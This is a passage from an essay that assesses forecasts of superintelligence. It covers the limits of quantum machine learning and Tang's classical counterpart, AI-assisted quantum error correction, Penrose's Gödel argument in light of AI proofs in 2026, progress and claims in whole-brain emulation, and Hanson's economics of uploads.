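where *A* is a table of known numbers, *b* is a list of known numbers and *x* is the list of unknowns. Many methods for finding patterns in data come down to solving equations of this form. With *n* unknowns, an ordinary computer needs at least *n* steps just to write down the solution. The number of steps in the quantum algorithm grows only with the logarithm of *n*, because it stores the whole solution in the amplitudes of a few qubits. Forty qubits are enough for a trillion unknowns.

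The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, set out four conditions for this speedup:

1. The computer has to load *b* into its qubits quickly. If the numbers come from an ordinary database, this requires a quantum memory that can look up many entries in superposition. If loading takes a number of steps that grows like *n*, the advantage has gone before the calculation starts.
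2. It also needs fast access to *A*, which usually means that most entries in the table are zero and that the computer can quickly find the others.
3. The equations have to be stable, so that small errors in *b* don't cause huge errors in *x*.
4. The user must not need the whole solution. The algorithm leaves *x* in the amplitudes, where a measurement reveals only a little about it. Reading any particular entry generally takes about *n* repetitions.

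The last condition applies even to someone who wants only one overall property of the solution. Kammerlander and colleagues point out that the number of measurements grows with the square of the precision, so an answer accurate to one part in a thousand takes about a million measurements. They still credit the algorithm with an exponential speedup, but 17 years after its invention, they list it among the methods for which nobody has yet identified suitable hard problems.

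Aaronson's deeper worry was that an ordinary computer might do just as well on the problems that met all the conditions. He gave the example of a fast quantum method that Lloyd and two colleagues proposed in 2013 for deciding which of two groups a new data point belongs to. The method works easily only if a few large numbers don't dominate the data, but in that case an ordinary computer can estimate the answer from a random sample. For an error of ε, the quantum method needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, and the sampling method needs a number proportional to 1/ε². For an error of 1 percent, the quantum method therefore takes a hundred times fewer steps, but it is still slower overall if each step takes millions of times longer.

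### How Tang matched a quantum speedup

Aaronson's worry proved justified for one of the field's best examples, a quantum algorithm for recommending products. Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash had designed it carefully to deal with the problem of loading the data. The input is a table of how much each of *m* users likes each of *n* products. They assumed that people's tastes follow a small number of patterns, *k*. The running time then depends on *k* and the logarithm of *m* × *n*, whereas every ordinary method known at the time took far longer on large tables.

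Ewin Tang set out to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match Kerenidis and Prakash's quantum algorithm, but found one that could, described in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018). Tang's algorithm uses their solution to the loading problem, which was to store the table in a tree of partial sums. The tree lets a quantum computer prepare its amplitudes quickly, but it also lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with the largest ones most likely to come up. A small sample of these entries contains enough information to estimate the patterns of taste and make a recommendation without reading the whole table. According to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), the quantum algorithm appeared in March 2016 and Tang's in July 2018, so the apparent exponential advantage lasted 27 months.

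Tang ruled out an exponential quantum advantage, but a smaller one remained possible. The bound on her algorithm's running time includes a factor of roughly *k*¹², where *k* is the number of patterns of taste, so ten patterns give a factor of about a trillion. She suspected that better techniques would reduce this. Her algorithm and the quantum one both assume that the system already knows a constant fraction of everyone's preferences, which no real shop does.

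Researchers have since found ordinary versions of several other quantum learning algorithms. *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) adds that these versions seem slower in practice than the best conventional methods, which read the table directly. Quantum linear algebra might therefore still beat the programs people use, but finding out will take large, fast, error-corrected machines and an efficient quantum memory. Few experts expect an ordinary algorithm to match the 2009 algorithm in its general form, because any quantum computation can be written as a system of linear equations, and an ordinary algorithm that solved all such systems equally fast would make quantum computers pointless.

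### Quantum machine learning in 2026

The most important recent result concerns memory. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proved that a small quantum computer can classify data that would otherwise require an exponentially larger machine. The method avoids the loading problem by never storing the data. The computer uses each example to rotate the qubits very slightly, then discards it. After enough examples, a quantum algorithm can use the accumulated rotations as if it had the whole dataset.

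The researchers tested the idea on film reviews and measurements of gene activity in single cells. They estimated that fewer than 60 logical qubits could replace between ten thousand and a million times as many stored numbers. These figures come from simulations on ordinary computers, and the researchers made the comparison with standard general-purpose methods, not with the neural networks now used for such tasks.

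The theorem applies to ordinary data, a result the field had wanted for years, but it does not show that a quantum computer would be faster. The quantum computer still has to receive the examples one at a time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary machine with enough memory to hold the data would take a comparable number of steps, and might finish sooner because its steps are faster. Film reviews fit easily on a laptop. The method would matter most where data arrives too fast to store, as in a particle collider.

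Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data is quantum, for example when a sensor passes its qubits straight to the computer without measuring them first. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci and Krzywda, 2026) simulates such a task with realistic errors. With 30 to 40 qubits, the quantum approach learned something that would take months or years of measurements to learn in the ordinary way. That could be valuable in physics, but it has little to do with learning from text, pictures or human behaviour.

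Results on practical datasets have been modest. *Matched but Not Better* (2026) found that quantum models matched ordinary ones on six medical datasets but did not beat them. It also warns that a comparison is meaningless if the quantum model is carefully tuned and the ordinary one is not. Such uneven tuning may explain some of the more exciting claims.

Asked whether the theoretical advantages matter in practice, Spiropulu and Neven answer, "We don't know yet." They point out that people discovered by experiment that neural networks work well, and that nobody can run the equivalent experiments on quantum computers until the machines can handle datasets of a useful size. Their most ambitious example is an algorithm for training certain neural networks. If a dataset has *n* examples and the network has about as many weights, *t* rounds of ordinary training take about *t* × *n*² steps, while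 the quantum algorithm would take *n* + *t* × log *n*. For a trillion examples and one round, the quantum algorithm would take about 10¹² steps instead of 10²⁴. But it depends on a large quantum memory that nobody has built, and it is still unclear whether such a memory can be protected from errors with reasonable overhead.

The hardware has improved. Kammerlander and colleagues report that several types of machine have shown growing numbers of logical qubits, and that some now have error rates low enough for error correction to work, meaning that adding physical qubits makes a logical qubit more reliable. Google's Willow processor has calculated how information spreads through a quantum system. Spiropulu and Neven say this task is beyond classical supercomputers and could help reveal the structure of molecules. But nobody has a machine like the one Hoefler and colleagues imagined, and the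 AI systems of 2026 don't use quantum computers.

Quantum computers may well become useful to AI as scientific instruments. Spiropulu and Neven suggest using them to calculate how electrons behave in molecules that are hard to simulate, then training ordinary AI models on the results. The plan is plausible because these calculations suit quantum computers and need little data to start. It would give an AI better information about chemistry, but wouldn't make it better at reasoning in general.

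### AI's help with quantum computers

So far, AI has helped quantum computing more than the reverse. Physical qubits constantly pick up errors, and measuring them directly to find those errors would destroy the calculation. Engineers therefore spread each logical qubit over many physical ones and measure only certain checks, which show that an error has occurred but not exactly which one. A program called a decoder then infers the most likely errors from the pattern of failed checks.

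Google's AlphaQubit does this with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The task suits a neural network because engineers can generate as many training examples with known answers as they like by inserting errors into a simulated quantum computer. They then refine the network with data from a real processor. Spiropulu and Neven report that AlphaQubit had a lower error rate than the best decoders designed by people. Neven's laboratory helped build it, so this is the developers' own assessment.

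Engineers also use AI to tune new quantum processors, which have many settings that affect one another, and to inspect chips for defects during manufacture. Google's team is trying to teach AI how changes to a chip's design affect its performance. None of the 1998 forecasts considered here included AI on ordinary chips helping people build quantum computers, although Bostrom's included uploads designing them in a similar way.

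### Penrose's argument

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose started from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 and argued that human understanding involves something no computer can do. If he is right, faster chips and better algorithms would not be enough to reproduce that understanding.

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for proving statements. For any consistent formal system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement *G* about whole numbers that amounts to "*F* cannot prove *G*". If *F* proved *G*, *G* would be false. So if *F* proves only true statements, it can't prove *G*, and *G* is therefore true.

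Penrose then supposes that some computer program captures everything mathematicians can reliably establish. Such a program is equivalent to a formal system *F*. Mathematicians trust their own methods, so they can see that *F* proves only truths, and therefore that *G* is true. But *F* can't prove *G*, so the mathematicians have established something the program can't. Penrose concludes that no program captures human mathematical understanding. The philosopher John Lucas had made a similar argument in 1961.

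Most logicians and computer scientists reject this argument, mainly because it assumes that mathematicians can see that *F* is reliable. A program that matched human mathematical ability would probably be enormously complicated, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it was consistent. Without knowing that, a person can prove only that *if* *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and a computer can prove that too. A computer can also prove the Gödel statement of a weaker system outright by working in a stronger one, as mathematicians do.

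Another reply to Penrose is that human mathematicians make mistakes. Gödel's theorem limits consistent systems, and a program that guesses and corrects itself as people do need not be consistent. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct their errors and agree on what is unassailably true. That fairly describes mathematics at its best, but it doesn't show that anyone could recognise the complete set of rules behind it.

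Penrose concluded that the mind does something uncomputable, so he needed a physical process that could be responsible. Ordinary quantum mechanics isn't enough, because a classical computer can simulate any quantum computer, though it may take exponentially longer. He therefore proposed new physics in which gravity causes quantum superpositions to collapse in a way that no computer can reproduce. On this theory, the quantum computers Google is building would be no more capable of understanding than a laptop, so people who cite Penrose as a reason to expect quantum AI have misunderstood him.

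The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. In the theory that he and Penrose published in 1996, the proteins in these tubes enter superpositions, and each collapse produces a moment of consciousness.

The standard objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for superpositions to last, because contact with surrounding molecules quickly destroys them. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition in a microtubule would last less than a trillionth of a second, while a nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and his colleagues disputed Tegmark's assumptions and calculated times of up to about a ten-thousandth of a second, which is still too short unless the brain can somehow protect the superposition. Grabowska and Gunia also repeat Aaronson's simpler point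 that people are not especially good at the tasks that suit quantum computers, such as factoring large numbers.

### The mathematics of 2026

Penrose argued that human understanding goes beyond computation most clearly in mathematics, so the proofs that AI produced in 2026 are unusually relevant. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. He wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, GeekRadar reported in December.

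In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, which suggests that the computers were not just searching for counterexamples faster than people can.

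These results refute the idea that computers running on ordinary chips can't do mathematics at the highest level. A computer can solve such problems without new physics, whatever mathematicians use to solve them. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so a defender of Penrose could argue that he supplied the insight. But he said that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end, and one person's guidance hardly explains dozens of results from several laboratories.

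Gödel's theorem still holds, but it never ruled out computers finding deep proofs. If a statement has a proof in Lean, a computer with unlimited time could find it by listing every possible proof in order of length. The open question was whether a computer could find deep proofs in a reasonable time, and AI systems have now done so. Each AI system still has limits of the kind Gödel described, but nobody has shown that mathematicians are free of them.

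The proofs do not show whether the systems that found them are conscious. Someone can consistently believe that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and experienced nothing while doing it. But this defence considerably weakens Penrose's case, because mathematical ability was his evidence that consciousness is uncomputable. Without it, the microtubule theory has only biological evidence to support it. The proofs also leave Pearce's claim about consciousness open. His claim about real-world tasks is more doubtful, though it is hard to assess without a list of tasks that require a unified experience.

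Neven has a rival theory, in which a moment of consciousness occurs when a superposition forms, not when it collapses. An advantage of this theory is that it suggests experiments, such as comparing isotopes of the anaesthetic gas xenon, which are almost identical chemically but can differ in their quantum properties. Spiropulu and Neven mention early, unpublished data in which some isotopes were stronger anaesthetics than others. If the result holds up, it would be evidence that quantum effects matter to how anaesthetics work, but it would fall far short of showing that a silicon computer can't be conscious, let alone that it can't be intelligent.

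### Does uncomputability rule out quantum superintelligence?

Grabowska and Gunia conclude that quantum technologies alone will not produce superintelligence. They are probably right, but their main argument is weak.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Quantum computers can't do this either. Grabowska and Gunia argue that reaching the singularity through quantum computing would seem to require solving problems of this kind, and that physics gives no reason to think any machine can solve them.

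Grabowska and Gunia are right that quantum computers cannot solve uncomputable problems, but their claim that superintelligence requires solving them is unsound. A superintelligence only has to outthink people, and nobody has shown that human minds can solve such problems. If superintelligence did require this, it would be impossible on every machine known to physics, not just quantum computers. Grabowska and Gunia also write that "quantum supremacy" does not appear feasible, because they tie it to solving uncomputable problems. The term normally means only that a quantum computer beats ordinary ones at some task, however useless, and Hoefler and colleagues treat that as already demonstrated.

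Grabowska and Gunia's argument about speed is more relevant. Experts don't expect quantum computers to quickly solve the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Many reasoning tasks are at least that hard in their general form. But an intelligent machine doesn't need a method that works quickly in every case. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of a given length is one of the hardest problems in NP, and AI found a great many proofs in 2026 without such a method.

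Their best point is that a machine learning by trial and error would still have to wait for the result of each action before learning from it, even if a quantum computer let it choose its actions in quadratically fewer steps. This objection is strong for a robot or a laboratory, but weaker for a program that practises on mathematics or code, where the result comes from another computer. Even then, a quadratic speedup would have to overcome the same slow hardware that cancels the advantage of Grover's search.

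## Whole-brain emulation: the plans and the progress

Unlike Penrose, most early forecasters thought an ordinary computer could run a mind if it had a detailed enough description of a brain. In 1998 Bostrom relied on molecular assemblers to get that description. A decade later, he and Sandberg worked out how people might get it with microscopes and conventional computers, and estimated when. Researchers have since mapped the complete wiring of a fly's brain, but nobody has produced a validated emulation of any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons.

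### From dead tissue to a running model

Technicians first use chemicals to preserve the structure of a dead brain, then stain it with heavy metals and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. They photograph every slice with an electron microscope in enough detail to show individual synapses.

Software then lines up the images and follows each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. The map shows little about how strongly each synapse acts or how easily each neuron fires. Researchers have to infer those properties from cell shapes, chemical labels, or recordings of living brains.

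They can then run the model, usually with a simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements. Finally, they compare the model's neural activity and behaviour with those of a real animal.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) show in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* why behaviour alone is a poor test of emulation, using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. They call this a simulation, because it reproduces the output without the process behind it. An emulation would have to work for the same internal reasons as the original brain, so it would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

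### The 2008 roadmap

That distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a plan they wrote after a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The participants included specialists in brain scanning and computational neuroscience, but also Hanson, Merkle and Freitas, so the plan was not independent of the earlier forecasts.

Its main hypothesis was that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, just as a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read. They would need a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects the others.

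Whole-brain emulation works only if details below some level can be ignored. Engineers can emulate an old computer without modelling the electrical currents in its chips, because only the ones and zeros affect the result. Turbulent water has no such level, so predicting its large movements means modelling the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that if brains were like turbulence, emulation would be infeasible.

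"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) describes 11 levels of detail at which a brain might be emulated, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most workshop participants settled on levels 4 to 6, which run from simple spiking neurons to models that include some of the cell's chemistry. Two hoped that a coarser model would be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to include the arrangement of proteins.

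For most levels, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power by multiplying the number of parts, the operations needed to update each one, and the updates per second. Level 5 divides each neuron into small electrical compartments, which gives

10¹⁵ compartments × 10³ operations × 10⁴ updates a second = 10²² operations a second.

They then projected when $1 million would buy that much computing. Their slower trend came from ordinary computers and their faster one from supercomputers.

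| Level | What the model tracks | Memory, terabytes | Operations a second | Year, slower trend | Year, faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
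| 7 | Proteins and gene activity as well | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

The table appears to contain two errors. The inputs for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸, and correcting this would delay that level by four to six years. The faster trend starts from Roadrunner, a 2008 supercomputer that cost about $100 million by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate. The last column therefore seems to describe machines at that price, and a $1 million computer would take about seven years longer.

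Even at Roadrunner's price, the faster trend was somewhat optimistic. Frontier, which cost about $600 million, became the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ operations a second on the standard test in 2022. AI data centres have since reached much higher speeds, at lower precision. Colossus 2 has about 1,500 times the computing power listed in the table for level 4 and about a seventh of that listed for level 5.

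Memory is a tighter limit. Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy 8,000 terabytes in 2019, but that much memory would have cost around $30 million at that year's prices. On their report's website, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. Their estimate of operations matches the corrected figure for level 4. They think the main hardware problems in emulating mammal brains are now fitting the model into memory and moving data between chips quickly enough.

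Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was detailed enough, it should be possible to emulate a human brain before the middle of the century, and the brains of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. Neither date has passed. They also saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate straight away.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) predicted that computing power and the cost of building automated scanning facilities would mainly limit large-scale emulation. Money could solve both problems, but the paper warned that it would do less to fill gaps in neuroscience. One worrying example was the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Biologists had published its wiring in 1986, but by 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of how its tiny neurons behaved electrically.

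### Sandberg's 100,000 futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, replaced the roadmap's single dates with a probability distribution. A computer generated 100,000 possible futures by drawing random values for each uncertain quantity:

- **Detail:** usually within about one level of a detailed electrical model.
- **Computing budget:** from $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
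- **Price of computing:** a curve fitted to past data, which rises quickly and then flattens as it approaches a limit.
- **Start of large-scale scanning research:** any time in the next 30 years.
- **Scanning:** about ten years of work from that start, with a standard deviation of ten years.
- **Neuroscience:** a much wider spread from the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

An emulation becomes possible when the slowest part is ready:

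arrival date = the latest of the dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

The median arrival date for emulation was 2064. A quarter of the arrivals came before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4 percent came before 2040. These figures assume that emulation is possible and eventually arrives. In a fifth of the modeled futures, computers never became powerful enough for emulation.

The result depends heavily on the computing trend. The median was 2059 with a different set of historical data and 2115 with a plain exponential, which follows the slower long-run trend and misses the speed-up after 2000. Sandberg wrote that such changes do not alter the conclusions drastically, but half a century is a large difference for anyone planning around the forecast.

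Hardware was the last part to arrive in 56 percent of the futures, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Sandberg had little to base the neuroscience estimate on, and he admitted that nobody could tell how long such a problem would take before making considerable progress on it. He explained that if hardware comes last, people will see emulations of smaller animals first and have plenty of warning, but if neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come suddenly, when computers are already powerful enough to run huge numbers of emulations.

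### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Sandberg expected someone to turn small-scale brain research into an industrial effort, and one candidate project was already under way. In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne with an IBM supercomputer. The team first set out to model a tiny column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons, and had the model running within a few years. In July 2009 Markram told a conference in Oxford that a human brain could be built in ten years.

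By 2015 the team had published a model of roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A rat has around 200 million neurons. The researchers had measured a sample of cells, then used an algorithm to place similar cells in a virtual block of tissue and determine which ones connected. This is a good way to study how a typical piece of cortex works, but it can't copy an individual brain because the wiring isn't traced from a particular animal. The project closed at the end of 2024, five years after Markram's date, without having simulated a human brain.

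In 2013 the European Commission selected a larger project, the Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Markram had promoted the idea of simulating the whole human brain in that time. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's management and narrow aims. After an independent review, the project was reorganised and Markram lost control of it. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. Its researchers produced detailed brain atlases, shared computing services and models for planning epilepsy surgery, but no working simulation of a human brain.

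Markram had the money and the computers, so his dates failed for a different reason from the dates for assemblers. Researchers have run networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Those networks use greatly simplified neurons and don't reproduce the wiring of any real brain. With more computing power, Markram could have run a bigger model, but he still would not have known what to put in it.

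### Mapping the wiring

The first complete wiring map, of the worm *C. elegans*, took 15 years. John White and his colleagues had a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, which wasn't powerful enough for the mapping, so they traced neurons through printed photographs with coloured pens. Their 1986 map combined images from five animals.

Machine learning now does most of the tracing. For FlyWire, the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, published in 2024, computer vision programs divided the images into neurons and people corrected the errors. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, puts the human effort at 33 person-years, or about 25 minutes for each of the brain's roughly 140,000 neurons. At the same rate, a mouse brain would take more than 16,000 person-years and a human brain about 20 million, so the feasibility of mapping larger brains depends heavily on how much correction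 the software leaves to people.

The software is improving quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest methods cut important kinds of error by a factor of ten or more. Other researchers are trying to give each neuron its own molecular barcode, so that a computer can match fragments of the same cell without a person checking them.

A second fly map covers a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It contains 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's September 2026 press release *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. The nerve cord carries commands to the muscles, so modellers no longer have to guess what happens between the brain and the body.

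The fly maps show that microscopes can scan a small brain without the nanotechnology that Sandberg had expected uploading to need. They don't show whether the same is true of a human brain, which is about 30 million times larger by volume, but the remaining difficulty in scanning looks more like a matter of cost than of whether it is possible in principle.

The cost has fallen a long way. In 2025 dollars, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron cost $16,500 to map in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Their three-page summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects about $1 by 2030 and sets two budget thresholds, $1 billion for mapping a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human one. Those budgets imply

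$1 billion ÷ 70 million neurons ≈ $14 per neuron for a mouse,

$100 billion ÷ 86 billion neurons ≈ $1.16 per neuron for a human.

At $100 a neuron, the mouse would cost $7 billion and the human $8.6 trillion.

The 2030 projection is very ambitious. From 1986 to 2025 the cost halved about every five years, and at that pace it would reach $1 around 2060. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to halve every nine months. Better tracing software could cut the cost suddenly, but mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a fish larva, so each one is harder to trace. Researchers cited by MIT's McGovern Institute expect a mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years, which is much closer to the historical pace.

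| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Recording of living neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete, with about ten individuals mapped | About half the neurons at once |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned; people were still correcting the tracing in 2025 | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | Up to tens of thousands of neurons |
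| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, or 1% |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples in hospital patients |

The mouse sample has about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have fully corrected only a small fraction of the reconstruction. In the human sample, they have corrected 104 of about 16,000 neurons. The next mouse projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres.

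### Working out what the wiring does

Forty years after the first map of a worm's nervous system, nobody can simulate a worm faithfully. The volunteer project OpenWorm has been trying since 2011 and can make a simulated worm crawl. In BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, the simulated worm senses its surroundings and moves in a realistic zigzag. Neither comes close to the behaviour of a real worm, which also learns to avoid harmful smells and searches methodically for food it has lost.

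Part of the difficulty is that electron microscope images miss much of what matters in a nervous system. They show little about which receptors sit at a synapse or which channels let current through a cell's membrane. Neurons also signal by releasing chemicals, including peptides, that drift to cells they aren't directly connected to. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of these peptides.

In an experiment published in 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on one neuron at a time in the worm's head while a microscope recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those expected from the wiring, largely because of chemicals released outside the synapses. A simulation based only on a perfect copy of the worm's wiring would therefore get many of these responses wrong.

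Researchers could fill the gaps by recording what every neuron does, but nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once precisely enough to see individual spikes. The most common method makes neurons glow when they are active and usually takes one to thirty pictures a second, but a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. Recordings typically run for minutes or hours, often with the animal's head held still.

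Recording will probably stay behind mapping. Laboratories can image dead tissue for years, and can speed up the work by buying more microscopes. Recording has to be done in a living animal, without damaging it, through tissue that scatters light. Zanichelli and colleagues think whole-brain recording at this level will remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. They want researchers to learn how structure relates to function in worms, flies and fish, where both can be measured, and then use that relationship to infer how the neurons of larger animals behave.

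Inferring function is therefore the step that has lagged most. Sandberg and Bostrom knew it was needed and called for a research push on it, but they expected computing power and scanning facilities to be the main constraints. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider a shortage of experimental data a bigger obstacle than hardware or algorithms. If they are right, Sandberg's 2014 forecast gave too much weight to hardware, and when emulation arrives depends more on neuroscience, which he found hardest to estimate.

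### The "uploaded" fly

A fly might seem to be an exception. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced in March that his San Francisco company, Eon Systems, had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. A video showed the fly walking, grooming itself and feeding. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that many fly neuroscientists had thought an upload was probably decades away.

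The brain model came from a 2024 paper by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Each neuron in it has a voltage, *V*, that rises when other neurons excite it and otherwise leaks back towards a resting value, *V*₀:

*τ* × d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*₀) + input.

When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Every neuron has the same threshold and the same constant *τ*, which sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by a single scaling factor for the whole brain, with a minus sign if the neuron inhibits its targets. Shiu's team found the scaling factor by trial and error.

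It's surprising that such a crude model works. When Shiu's team activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the signal reached the neurons that drive feeding, and the model also predicted parts of the circuit for grooming. But flies are a favourable case. Mineault explains that their wiring is similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what they do, whereas learning shapes much more of how a mammal's cortex works.

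Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by five requirements, and Eon's fly comes fairly close to meeting them.

| Requirement | Eon's fly |
|---|---|
| Nearly all the neurons | Just short: about 125,000 of 140,000, with no nerve cord |
| An accurate map of the synapses | Met for the brain |
| A variety of cell types | Doubtful: neurons excite or inhibit, and are otherwise identical |
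| Neurons at least as detailed as single points with a voltage | Met |
| Timing fine enough for individual spikes | Met |

The website for their report requires 95 percent of the neurons, and an earlier version required 90 percent. Eon's model has about 89 percent. Shiu helped write the report and owns shares in Eon, so the definition isn't entirely independent of the company. The definition is also only a minimum, so a model could meet all five requirements and still behave nothing like the animal.

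The video gives little evidence that this one behaves like a fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that the simulated body already contained routines for walking and grooming, and that the brain model only switched them on. Random signals sent to the same body could also have produced what looked like fly behaviour. The glowing neurons in the video came from a different model, of the fly's visual system. Carboncopies is a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, so it had no obvious reason to play down a real success.

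Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining what he had measured. He acknowledged that the company couldn't trace the fly's motor neurons and that the model couldn't form long-term memories. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

The male map, which includes the nerve cord, prompted another round of demonstrations in September, including a fly that played the video game Beat Saber. Its creator admitted that it had been trained on a single song and couldn't play others. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with published code did not run a complete loop from sensation to movement, and he concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly.

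The summary of the 2025 report estimates that a real emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could happen within a decade and would cost a few hundred million dollars at most. Sandberg and Bostrom had already proposed a good test for an emulation, which is to teach an animal something before scanning its brain and then see whether the emulation remembers it. Eon's fly could not have passed, because its map came from an untrained fly and its model ignored every difference between synapses except their number and sign.

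## The expectation that brain emulations would precede AI

Robin Hanson, who worked in AI before he became an economist, made the best-known case that people would copy a mind before they could design one. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), he relied on the same idea as the 2008 roadmap, that engineers could copy a brain without a theory of how it thinks. He compared this to porting a program to a different kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works if she understands the language it is written in. Hanson assumed that AI researchers would need a theory of how thinking works, because they would have to design their program from scratch.

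### Why Hanson expected emulation first

After nine years in the field, Hanson had the impression that AI might be one of the hardest design problems people ever faced, though he admitted that many of his colleagues disagreed. He also expected computers to match the brain's power well before anyone could program them to think. Until then, hardware would be plentiful, but a copied brain would be the only intelligent software to run on it.

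He later put numbers on the delay. Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, a talk that shares its title with his 2016 book about emulations, or "ems", described asking AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their field had come in that time towards human-level ability. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace the whole distance takes

20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years, or 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years.

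Brain emulation seemed closer than AI. In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson listed only three requirements for it: cheap parallel computers, detailed scans of individual brains, and computer models of every kind of brain cell. He suggested in his book that all three could be ready within about a century.

Hanson's comparison was uneven because he judged AI by its past rate of progress but emulation by a list of what remained to be done. If he had asked neuroscientists what percentage of the way they had come towards modelling brain cells, emulation might have looked centuries away too. Sandberg was more careful about the order. According to the magazine Reason, he told a Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference, that "we're going to end up with uploaded humans" if AI did not arrive first.

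### From cheap copies to low wages

Hanson's main example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone lends her the money for a second computer, and she copies herself onto it. The copy needs no childhood or training, so she starts work immediately and repays the loan from her earnings. The lawyer agrees as long as she thinks the copy's life would be worth living.

If a few lawyers think this way, they will keep making copies of themselves until the wage falls to the lowest that any of them will accept. Suppose that running a copy costs $10,000 a year and the least demanding lawyer wants another $2,000 for herself. Wages for contract lawyers would then fall towards $12,000, even if a human lawyer needs more than that to live on. A large fraction of all contract lawyers might be copies of one person.

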